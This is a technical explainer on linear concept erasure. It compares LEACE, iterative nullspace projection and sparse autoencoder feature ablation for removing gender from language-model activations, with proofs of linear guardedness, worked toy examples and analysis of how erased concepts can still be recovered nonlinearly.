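# What linear concept erasure guarantees: LEACE and nullspace projection compared with sparse feature ablation

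## Concepts in activations and three ways of removing them

Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a neural network so that a predictor can no longer read a chosen attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers use it for fairness, to keep decisions from depending on a protected attribute, and for interpretability, to see how removing a concept changes the model's behaviour. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) were designed to erase concepts, while sparse feature ablation came from a separate effort to break a model's internal vectors into parts that people can understand.

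The three methods differ in what we can prove about the result. LEACE has a theorem showing that no linear predictor can recover the concept from the edited activations. INLP aims for the same result through repeated projections, but removes more than necessary. Sparse feature ablation has no comparable theorem, but it lets a person inspect the features before removing them.

### Biographies, professions and gender

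Much of the literature tests erasure on *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies span 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 texts) down to rapper (1,406). The opening sentence of each biography names the occupation, so the researchers removed it and used a classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. They took gender from the pronouns and acknowledged that a binary label leaves some people out. In their made-up example, the task is to predict that Nancy is a nurse from a text saying that she graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support.

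Gender helps with that task, which is a problem. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based only on which words occur correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it got right. A recruiter who relied on it would make the profession's gender imbalance worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting first names, pronouns and titles. The gaps between men and women shrank and overall accuracy barely changed, but for some occupations the gap stayed large. A neural network trained to predict gender from the scrubbed texts was right 68.2% of the time, on a sample where chance accuracy was 50%. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still revealed gender, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. These limits are a reason to edit vectors instead of text.

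### Activations, probes and projections

When a language model processes a biography, each layer computes a vector called an activation, written X (or x for a single text). An activation stored as input for another classifier is called an embedding. The concept label, Z, is the attribute to remove, which here is gender. The task label is profession.

A probe is a small predictor trained to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe for gender computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·x + c, and predicts "female" when the sum is positive, so the boundary between its two predictions is flat. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network with a hidden layer, can learn a curved boundary.

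Whether to use a simple or a more powerful probe depends on the purpose. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which nonlinear probes also did well on randomised labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. This is a reason to prefer a simple probe when studying what a model has learned. When checking an erasure, however, researchers want the probe most capable of recovering the concept.

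For linear probes the statistic that matters is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Code gender as 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The covariance between one coordinate and gender is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z) = p(1-p)\,\big(\text{mean of } X_i \text{ among women} - \text{mean of } X_i \text{ among men}\big).$$

If half the biographies describe women, and the coordinate averages 0.8 for them and 0.2 for men, its covariance with the gender label is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. The cross-covariance matrix collects these values for every coordinate of X and every class of Z. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that this whole matrix is zero, or equivalently that all classes have the same mean vector, exactly when no linear probe can achieve a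 lower convex loss than a constant prediction.

An eraser is a function applied to activations to produce such a state, and linear erasers work by projection. A projection maps the space onto a smaller subspace, and the rank of the edit is the number of independent directions lost. An orthogonal projection onto the vertical axis moves the point (3, 4) to the nearest point on that axis, (0, 4). An oblique projection along the direction (2, 1) moves it at a slant to (0, 2.5), which is farther away. But erasure determines only which direction must be removed, not where the points land, so an oblique projection can disturb a whole cloud of points less than an orthogonal one.

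### The three procedures

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict gender from the embeddings, then projects every embedding orthogonally onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0, where w is the probe's weight vector. That probe can no longer detect gender, but a new one trained on the projected embeddings often can, using another direction. INLP removes that direction too and repeats the process until new probes do no better than guessing. With a two-valued label, each round removes at most one dimension. The researchers trained 300 probes in succession on embeddings of the biographies from BERT, a Google language model.

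LEACE replaces the loop with a single calculation. It is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, computed from the mean of the embeddings, the covariances among their coordinates and their cross-covariance with gender. The map first rescales the embeddings so that they spread equally in all directions. It then projects out the direction along which gender varies and undoes the rescaling. The output has zero cross-covariance with gender. Among all affine maps that achieve this, LEACE minimizes the mean squared distance between the original and edited embeddings. For a two-valued label, it removes one direction.

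Sparse feature ablation begins with no concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, the decomposition is

$$x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + e(x).$$

The vector b is a bias, the same for every input. Each d_j is a decoder direction, a fixed vector of length one. The number f_j(x) is the activation strength of latent j on this input, and it is zero for most latents. The error e(x) is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. Training uses no labels and penalises both the size of the error and the total activation strength. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates. The errors still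 accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

To ablate a set S of latents is to set their strengths to zero (or to their average values). In the zeroing case the edited activation is

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

The edit leaves the bias and the error unchanged, including any information about gender in the error. It also varies from text to text. If none of the chosen latents is active on a biography, its embedding does not change. INLP and LEACE, by contrast, apply one fixed map to every embedding.

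### Which labels each procedure needs

All of these erasers can be applied to a new text without a gender label, but they differ in what is needed to build them.

| Procedure | Gender labels | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | To train the probe in every round | Profession labels, in a refined version |
| LEACE | Once, to compute the cross-covariance | None |
| Sparse ablation, latents chosen by a person | None | A trained SAE, profession labels, human judgement |
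| Sparse ablation, latents chosen by a gender probe | To choose the latents | A trained SAE |

The case without gender labels comes from Marks and colleagues, who trained a profession classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession labels are identical in such data, so no statistic could separate them, and fitting LEACE would erase both. The real advantage of an interpretable dictionary is that a person can often tell whether a latent represents gender or profession by reading the texts that activate it.

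Sparse feature ablation can still involve supervision, though. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the choice of latents in two ways. In one, a language model replaces the human judge. In the other, a probe trained on the gender label ranks the latents, so their selection is supervised even though the dictionary was learned without labels.

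*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) describes a hybrid method that uses no concept labels. It groups documents into clusters, picks the latents most informative about cluster membership, and gives LEACE the embeddings' coordinates along those latents' directions in place of Z. The LEACE theorem then applies to those coordinates. Whether the erasure also affects the attribute of interest depends on how well the clusters match that attribute.

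### Unreadable, unused, or without effect

"Removing gender" can mean at least three things, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. One is to prevent a given class of predictors from recovering gender from the edited embeddings. Another is to stop a particular profession classifier from using gender. A third is to change the language model's behavior by editing an activation partway through the computation and letting the rest run.

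A probe can recover a property from a model's activations even if the model never uses that property. Belinkov identifies this as the main limitation of probing, since a probe shows only that the activations and the property are correlated. He cites work in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had been trained on. A profession classifier could therefore make no use of gender even though a probe can easily recover it from the classifier's activations.

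*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) only partly supports the argument in *Null It Out* that a network's final linear layer cannot take gender into account if its inputs are guarded against linear probes. For a classifier with two possible outputs, the paper proves, under some assumptions, that the predictions cannot leak the erased concept. For classifiers with more outputs, it constructs cases where the predictions reveal the concept completely. The biographies have 28 professions, so the two-output proof does not cover them.

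A further problem is that later layers of a running model can rebuild a concept after it has been erased. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from a model's activations. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear probe could read the quantity nearly as well as it could without the erasure. The erasure had worked where it was applied, but the model still held enough information to reconstruct the quantity. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, adds that when a cue is removed from one place, its influence may already have entered later computation or may sit in other units. Experimenters therefore have to measure an erasure's effect on behaviour directly.

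The procedures also have different aims. LEACE is designed first to remove readability, in the hope that the other effects will follow. *Null It Out* aims for an "oblivious" classifier and removes readability to get one. Marks and colleagues directly target what one classifier uses. Karvonen and colleagues use concept erasure to evaluate autoencoders and say they are not trying to improve erasure itself.

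### A proof about every predictor, a score from one

LEACE guarantees linear guardedness. Activations are linearly guarded when no linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the text. The guarantee covers every linear predictor, including those nobody has trained, and every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

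A low probe score is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one predictor, trained in one way on one sample, failed. After the first projection in INLP, for example, the first probe is useless by construction, but a new linear probe may well succeed. Nonlinear probes can also mislead. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, labelled by male or female association. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, and a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) also dropped to chance. However, a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender information with 85.0% accuracy.

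That last figure does not contradict any guarantee, since INLP aims only at linear predictors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for protection against all adversaries and consider earlier methods still vulnerable to nonlinear ones.

The proof has two other limits. First, it applies to a distribution, but in practice the means and covariances are estimated from a finite sample. Guardedness then holds on that sample but, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, not necessarily on new data. Second, it covers only the dataset as a whole. Gender can be unreadable across all the biographies but still readable among the nurses, because differences within professions can cancel in the overall averages. *Null It Out* addresses this by using the profession labels in the table to train each round's probe on a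 single, randomly chosen profession.

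## What the proofs establish about least-squares erasure

LEACE's guarantee rests on a definition of when a label counts as erased from activations. A short proof reduces this definition to a condition on class averages, and an exact formula gives the edit that meets the condition with the smallest change in squared distance. Most users care about a task or a model's behaviour rather than squared distance, so the value of a small edit depends on how the activations are used next.

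### Guarded labels

The definition in *LEACE* ranks possible inputs by how well a family of predictors can do with them. Take a family of predictors that includes every constant one, and a family of loss functions. For each loss there is a lowest expected loss that the family can reach when predicting Z from X. X guards Z if no other random vector X′ would make that lowest loss any higher:

$$X \in \underset{X'}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \inf_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X'), Z)\big] \quad \text{for every loss } \mathcal{L} \text{ in the family.}$$

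In other words, X is among the worst possible inputs for predicting Z.

The worst case is an input that is always the zero vector, because every predictor then has a constant output. The lowest loss a constant prediction can achieve is the trivially attainable loss. For example, if half the biographies describe women, the best constant prediction of gender is a probability of one half, which gives a cross-entropy loss of one bit per biography. No input can raise the lowest loss above this level, because a predictor can always give the same output for every input. So X guards Z exactly when no predictor in the family achieves a loss below the trivially attainable loss.

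Linear guardedness is guardedness for predictors of the form η(x) = Ax + c, where A is a matrix of weights and c is a constant, and for all non-negative convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of the two losses.

### Equal class means are sufficient

*LEACE* uses Jensen's inequality to prove that equal class means imply linear guardedness. The inequality extends the definition of convexity from two predictions to any number. If the predictions share a target, replacing them all with their average never raises the expected loss. Suppose a probe outputs 0.2 for one woman's biography and 0.8 for another's, and the correct answer is 1 for both. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If the probe had output 0.5 for both, the average squared error would have been 0.25.

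Now apply this within each class. For any linear predictor,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(AX + c,\, Z)\big] &\ge \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z] + c,\; Z)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(A\,\mathbb{E}[X] + c,\; Z)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line replaces each prediction with the average prediction for its class. Because the predictor is linear, that average equals its output at the class's mean activation. The second line uses the assumption that every class mean equals the overall mean. The right-hand side is then the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant AE[X] + c for every text. That loss can't be lower than the best constant predictor's, so the original predictor's loss can't be either.

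The first line of the argument requires the predictor to be linear. A nonlinear predictor's average output over a class generally differs from its output at the class mean, so the argument doesn't show that erasure protects against nonlinear predictors.

### Equal class means are also necessary

For the other direction, suppose the class means differ. Start from the constant predictor that gives each class its share of the data as a probability, and let the weights move away from zero. With p_j the share of class j, the slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights for that class is

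$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - Z_j)\,X\big] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_j).$$

If this covariance is not zero, a small step in the weights along it lowers the loss, and the resulting linear predictor beats every constant one. Constant prediction can therefore be optimal under cross-entropy only if the cross-covariance is zero. The formula from the previous section carries over to any number of classes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

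Since every class has a positive share, zero cross-covariance and equal class means are the same condition.

Together, the two halves of the proof show that if no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, then none does under any other convex loss, because the class means must be equal. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how strongly a representation encodes a concept by how much a fitted probe improves on the loss of the best constant predictor. For a binary concept and a logistic probe trained to its optimum, a score of zero would imply linear guardedness on the data in question.

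### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

*LEACE* adds another equivalent condition, that every linear predictor has the same mean output in each class. If the class means are equal, this follows from linearity. Conversely, the map that returns X unchanged is a linear predictor, so if its mean output is the same in every class, the class means are equal. The paper calls this statistical parity. For a linear profession classifier applied to guarded biographies, this means the average score for "surgeon" is the same for women and men.

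The property concerns scores, but a decision usually depends on whether a score passes a threshold. For example, an activation with a single coordinate might equal 1 with probability 3/4 and −3 with probability 1/4 for women, and −1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4 for men. Both groups average zero, so gender is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "positive means female" is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

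This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy jumps when a score crosses the threshold and so is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly notes that even when group means are equal, a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But a probe trained to its optimum with logistic loss outputs a constant on guarded data, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The theorem thus covers linear probes as people normally train them, though someone who searched directly for a good threshold could sometimes do better.

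### Which affine maps guard a label

Suppose the eraser is an affine map, r(x) = Px + b. A constant shift has no effect on a covariance, and a matrix passes straight through it, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ},$$

where Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix. The edited activations are linearly guarded exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. For gender, the columns all point along the difference between the mean activation for women and the mean for men, so P has to remove that one direction. With k classes there are at most k − 1 directions to remove, because each text belongs to exactly one class and the columns therefore sum to zero. Erasing all 28 professions would take at most 27.

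This condition is weak, since even the zero matrix satisfies it, and that matrix replaces every biography's activation with the same vector. *LEACE* therefore minimizes the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations, E‖PX + b − X‖², over the maps that satisfy the condition.

### Deriving the formula

The expected squared distance between the original and edited activations is the sum of two terms. The first is the expected squared distance that the edit moves the centred activations (those with the mean subtracted), and the second is the squared distance that it moves the overall mean. Setting the constant b to E[X] − PE[X] makes the second term zero without affecting the first, so the rest of the argument involves only the centred activations.

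Next, we whiten the activations. Let Σ_XX be their covariance matrix and let W be the inverse of its square root (a pseudoinverse if the activations do not vary in some directions). The coordinates of W(X − E[X]) are uncorrelated, and each coordinate that varies has variance one. We then rotate the whitened space so that its first few coordinates span the columns of WΣ_XZ. Only these coordinates covary with the concept.

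Every original coordinate X_i is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and so is its edited version. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, the mean squared difference between X_i and its edited version is just the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. Guardedness forces the weights on the concept coordinates to zero. Nothing constrains the other weights, so the cheapest choice is to leave them as they are. Undoing the whitening gives the LEACE formula:

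$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Here P with the subscript WΣ_XZ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the concept coordinates, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, unwhitens that part and subtracts it from the original activation.

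For a two-valued label, write δ for the difference between the two class means. When Σ_XX is invertible, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\delta}\;\delta.$$

The numerator is, up to scale, the output of the best least-squares probe for the concept. So LEACE runs that probe on each text and moves the activation along the line between the class means in proportion to the probe's output.

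*LEACE* also covers concepts that take continuous values, such as size or age. The formula is the same, but the guarantee then holds only for linear regression with squared error.

### One map for every norm

The same LEACE edit minimizes the distance defined by every inner product. This includes Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much the data vary along it.

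This follows from the derivation, which solves a separate problem for each coordinate and works in any set of perpendicular axes. Any squared distance that comes from an inner product is, in suitable axes, a weighted sum of squared differences between coordinates. The weights determine how much each coordinate's error counts, but each error is already as small as the constraint allows, so changing the weights cannot change the best map. The solution is unique except in directions where the activations never vary or where the chosen norm gives no weight. The formula makes no change in the non-varying directions.

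The result holds even for norms that ignore all but one direction. For example, we can measure an edit only by how much it changes the score of a linear classifier that was trained on the original activations and then frozen. Because this score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the result applies to it. Among all affine maps that guard the concept, LEACE changes the scores of every such classifier by the smallest mean squared amount.

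### A four-point example

*LEACE* illustrates the map with a small example. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. X₁ has zero covariance with Z, while X₂ has a covariance of 1 with Z, so a guarding map has to remove the X₂ direction.

The obvious solution is to set X₂ to zero, which projects each point orthogonally onto the horizontal axis. LEACE instead replaces X₂ by X₁.

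| Z | Original point | Orthogonal edit | Squared distance | LEACE edit | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

The orthogonal edit has a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. Both hide Z completely, since after either edit the two values of Z share the same pair of points. X₂ also contains a copy of X₁, which is unrelated to Z. LEACE's distance is smaller because it restores this copy from X₁, while the orthogonal projection discards it.

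For any two-valued concept, LEACE replaces the coordinate along the difference between the class means with its best linear prediction from the perpendicular coordinates, none of which covary with the concept. The mean squared change to the representation equals the variance that this prediction leaves unexplained.

LEACE uses an oblique projection, whereas earlier work assumed that the eraser should be an orthogonal one. Guardedness does not determine the target line, so LEACE can project the points onto the diagonal line X₂ = X₁, which is closer to the data on average. The oblique and orthogonal projections coincide only in special cases. For a two-valued concept, they coincide when the coordinate along the mean difference is uncorrelated with every perpendicular coordinate, and neural network activations have no particular reason to satisfy that condition. But oblique projection can lengthen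 vectors, which causes trouble when an eraser acts at many layers of a running model.

### Earlier methods with the same guarantee

Two older erasers, mean projection and full-rank spectral attribute removal (SAL), also satisfy the condition PΣ_XZ = 0. *LEACE* uses this to show that both achieve linear guardedness, which their inventors had not proved. Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022, projects activations orthogonally to remove the difference between two class means. SAL, by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, removes the leading singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they covary with the label. The version *LEACE* calls full-rank SAL removes as many of these directions as the rank of the matrix, and therefore its whole column space. *LEACE* also shows that mean projection and full-rank SAL are the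 same method when the label has two values.

LEACE shares its guarantee with these methods, but its edit is smaller. For a two-valued label, mean projection removes all the variance along the mean difference, while LEACE removes only the part that other coordinates cannot predict. Mean projection and SAL also have no constant term, so unless the data are centred, they shift the overall mean, which makes the edit larger.

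### How much the missing label costs

LEACE has to edit a new text without knowing its label. *LEACE* also derives an eraser called Oracle LEACE, which does see the label of every text it edits:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,\big(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

The formula regresses the activations on the labels and keeps the residual, with a shift that preserves the overall mean. When Z is a class label, the formula subtracts the mean of the text's class and adds the overall mean. This shifts every activation in a class by the same amount and gives all classes the same mean. The result is the nearest to X on average of all random vectors that have zero cross-covariance with Z, so no eraser that achieves linear guardedness can change X less on average.

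In the four-point example, the oracle has no advantage because Z equals X₂ − X₁, so LEACE can recover the label exactly and makes the same edit. The oracle does better if X₂ = X₁ + Z + N, where N is another independent random sign. X₂ − X₁ then gives only the sum Z + N. LEACE still replaces X₂ with X₁, which removes N along with Z and produces a mean squared change of 2. The oracle subtracts only Z, for a mean squared change of 1. Setting X₂ to zero produces a mean squared change of 3.

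For two-valued labels, LEACE's mean squared edit equals the oracle's divided by R², the share of the label's variance that the best least-squares probe explains. (This R² is also Pont and Garth's score, in its normalised squared-error form.) LEACE's edit is therefore twice the oracle's if the probe explains half the variance, and ten times the oracle's if it explains a tenth. In the second case, both edits may still be small in absolute terms because the class means lie close together.

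The same reasoning shows why the optimality claim holds only among affine erasers. If a nonlinear predictor estimates the label from the activation better than any linear one can, an eraser could use that estimate to set how far each point moves along the mean difference. The class means would still be equal, and the average edit would be smaller than LEACE's. However, such an eraser would first need a good nonlinear predictor, and it would no longer have a closed formula.

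### Keeping the covariance with a task

The LEACE objective does not include task performance. A direction in which the activations barely vary contributes little to squared distance, even if a profession classifier depends on it heavily. When the concept and the task are correlated, as gender and profession are in the biographies, erasing the concept will usually reduce performance on the task.

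Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the task to the problem. Their method is called SPLINCE, for "Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation" (the first version of the paper called it SPLICE). If Y is the task label, SPLINCE imposes two conditions,

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

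and makes the smallest edit that satisfies both. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second preserves the covariance between every coordinate and the task label. In the whitened space, the map sends the concept directions to zero, leaves the task directions in place, and does not touch anything perpendicular to both.

The extra condition makes the edit larger. When the concept Z and the task Y are each a single number, let ρ be the correlation between the best linear predictions of Z and Y from X. SPLINCE's mean squared edit is 1/(1 − ρ²) times LEACE's. If ρ is zero, the two methods are identical. At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is about five, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If the concept and the task lie in the same direction, no map can satisfy both conditions.

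In the original four-point example, suppose the task is to predict X₂ itself. Its covariances with the two coordinates are 1 and 2. LEACE turns each point into (X₁, X₁), which reduces the second covariance to 1. SPLINCE turns each point into (X₁, 2X₁), which keeps both covariances but moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

### When the smaller edit makes no difference

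In the example, SPLINCE preserves no information that LEACE destroys. Both edits leave only X₁ in the activation, at different scales. A linear classifier trained on the edited points can rescale its input, so it will make the same predictions in both cases.

Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. The kernel, or nullspace, of a projection is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the subspace it maps points onto. They show that a linear head (a final linear layer) retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after any two projections with the same kernel, even if their ranges differ.

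The proof is short. Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. For any activation x, the difference x − Qx lies in the kernel of Q, because applying Q a second time changes nothing. It therefore lies in the kernel of P as well, which gives Px = PQx. A head with weights a that reads Px then computes

$$a^{\top}Px = a^{\top}P\,(Qx) = (P^{\top}a)^{\top}(Qx),$$

so a head with weights Pᵀa can compute the same thing from Qx. The argument works equally well in the other direction. Training on Px and training on Qx therefore search the same set of functions, and if that set has a single best member, both find it.

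Mean projection, full-rank SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same kernel, the column space of the cross-covariance matrix. If someone erases gender from stored embeddings and then fits an unregularised linear profession classifier, the choice among these four therefore does not affect the predictions. The classifier's constant term absorbs any differences in their constant shifts.

The task suffers the same loss in each case. For squared error and a single concept and task, removing the kernel destroys a fraction ρ² of the task variance that a linear predictor could explain before. With X₂ as the task, ρ² is one half, and X₁ alone explains half the variance of X₂. Choosing a better range cannot reduce this loss, because the guarantee itself causes it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* provides some empirical support for the idea that the association between concept and task drives the damage. It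 derives an approximate formula for how much task performance linear predictors lose under LEACE, and the formula uses only statistics from before the erasure. On 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

### Regularised and frozen heads

The equivalence no longer holds once training includes a penalty on the weights. Suppose a head in the four-point example must output s·X₁. After the orthogonal edit its input is (X₁, 0), so it needs a weight of s, and the squared penalty is s². After LEACE it can split the weight between two equal coordinates, which lowers the penalty to s²/2. After SPLINCE the penalty is s²/5. Because the same function incurs a smaller penalty in some ranges than in others, the penalty shrinks the predictions by different amounts. Holstege and colleagues find that these differences get smaller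 as the regularisation weakens.

A frozen head is the other exception, because it cannot adapt to the new range. Suppose a head has learned to predict X₂ by reading the second coordinate. It outputs 0 after the orthogonal edit, X₁ after LEACE and 2X₁ after SPLINCE, with mean squared errors of 2, 1 and 2. LEACE has the lowest error because the task is the coordinate itself, so the head's error is exactly the change in its score, which LEACE minimizes. SPLINCE keeps the full covariance with the task but overshoots, so its error equals that of the orthogonal edit. Preserving a covariance is therefore a different goal from preserving accuracy, and which of them serves a frozen classifier better depends on the task and on how the classifier turns scores into decisions.

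The later layers of a language model are also frozen, and they are nonlinear, so neither theorem predicts how they will respond to an edit. *LEACE* tests this experimentally and reports that SAL damaged language modelling more than LEACE did in every model tested. The size of the edit does seem to matter for these layers, even though both methods remove the same linear information where they are applied.

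## What linear guardedness leaves recoverable

LEACE's theorem covers linear predictors, convex losses, the distribution used to compute the means and covariances, and the dataset as a whole. Outside any one of these limits, someone may still recover the concept from activations that satisfy the theorem exactly, as examples with only a few points can show.

### A concept stored in a product

Let X₁ and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁Z. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have Z = +1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have Z = −1. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so neither coordinate covaries with Z, and LEACE returns the activations unchanged.

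The product of the coordinates is X₁X₂ = X₁²Z = Z, so a probe that can multiply them gets every label right. A small neural network can do the same without multiplying the coordinates together, because |X₁ + X₂| is 2 when Z = +1 and 0 when Z = −1, and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value.

In this example, the class means give little information about the rest of the distribution. The concept determines how the coordinates vary together, which a linear probe cannot detect.

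### High accuracy with equal means

The threshold rule in the previous section could be right 75% of the time despite equal class means because the error rate is not a convex loss. Other distributions allow higher accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally common, with class 0 always at 0 and class 1 at 1 three quarters of the time and at −3 otherwise. Class 1 also has mean 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, so the label is linearly guarded and LEACE again changes nothing. But the rule "class 1 if x is above 0.5" correctly classifies all of class 0 and three quarters of class 1, for an overall accuracy of 87.5%.

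Ordinary training would not find this rule. A logistic probe with the score x − 0.5 makes the same decisions, but its cross-entropy is 1.24 bits per example, compared with 1 bit for a constant prediction. The loss is higher because the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong class for the points at −3. Each of these points has a loss of about 5.1 bits but counts as only one mistake in the error rate.

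Rarer and more distant outliers push the accuracy higher. If class 1 sits at 1 with probability 1 − ε and at −(1 − ε)/ε otherwise, its mean is still zero and the cut is right with probability 1 − ε/2. For ε = 0.01, the outliers sit at −99 and the accuracy is 99.5%. Guardedness rules out only perfect accuracy, because if a flat boundary completely separated the two classes, their means would lie on opposite sides of it and could not be equal.

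These high accuracies depend on skewed distributions within the classes. If each class is symmetric about the shared mean, any linear boundary puts at least half of one class on the wrong side, so accuracy on balanced classes cannot exceed 75%.

The claim in the *LEACE* abstract that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is therefore too broad. If a classifier is a rule that outputs a class, the outlier example is a counterexample. The paper's proofs cover only convex losses and average scores.

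Ravfogel and colleagues also define an accuracy-based version of guardedness in *Log-linear Guardedness*. They motivate it with a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half, so its accuracy is perfect but its loss is close to that of guessing. However, multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would push its loss towards zero, so the activations would not be close to guarded unless the family of probes limited the size of the weights. The outlier example supports the same distinction without this difficulty.

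The accuracy-based version has a useful consequence for decisions. Suppose half the biographies describe women, and no linear rule predicts gender with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Let a linear hiring classifier select a share a of the women and b of the men. If we treat each selection as a guess of "woman" and each rejection as a guess of "man", the guesses are right with probability

$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b).$$

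Since this can't exceed 1/2 + ε, a exceeds b by at most 2ε. Swapping the guesses shows that b also exceeds a by at most 2ε. This bound holds however unevenly women and men are spread across professions. But LEACE does not guarantee the premise, so the bound may not hold for LEACE-edited activations.

### Classifiers stacked on classifiers

A downstream classifier trained on guarded activations can make a concept easier for linear probes to read by converting a nonlinear pattern into a linear one. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no processing step can add mutual information about the concept. Mutual information counts every statistical dependence, including nonlinear ones that linear probes cannot read.

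Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if activations are guarded against simplified probes, the predictions of a downstream classifier with two outputs are guarded against them too. A simplified probe reports one of two fixed probabilities, such as 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which side of a flat boundary the activation falls. The downstream classifier also divides the space with a flat boundary, so anything a simplified probe could do with the classifier's output, another simplified probe could do directly with the activations.

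LEACE does not satisfy this assumption, because a simplified probe is a threshold. In the outlier example, the classifier that cuts at 0.5 outputs a single bit, from which a second probe can recover about 0.55 of the 1 bit of information in Z.

With more outputs, the predictions can reveal everything. Ravfogel and colleagues consider data with a cluster in each quadrant of the plane, and the four points of the product example are the simplest case. Give a four-output classifier the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, then gives the correct quadrant a probability of

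$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{-2\alpha})^2},$$

or 99.5% when α is 3. By symmetry, the same holds at the other three points. The quadrant determines Z, so a second classifier that reads the first one's predictions recovers the concept every time.

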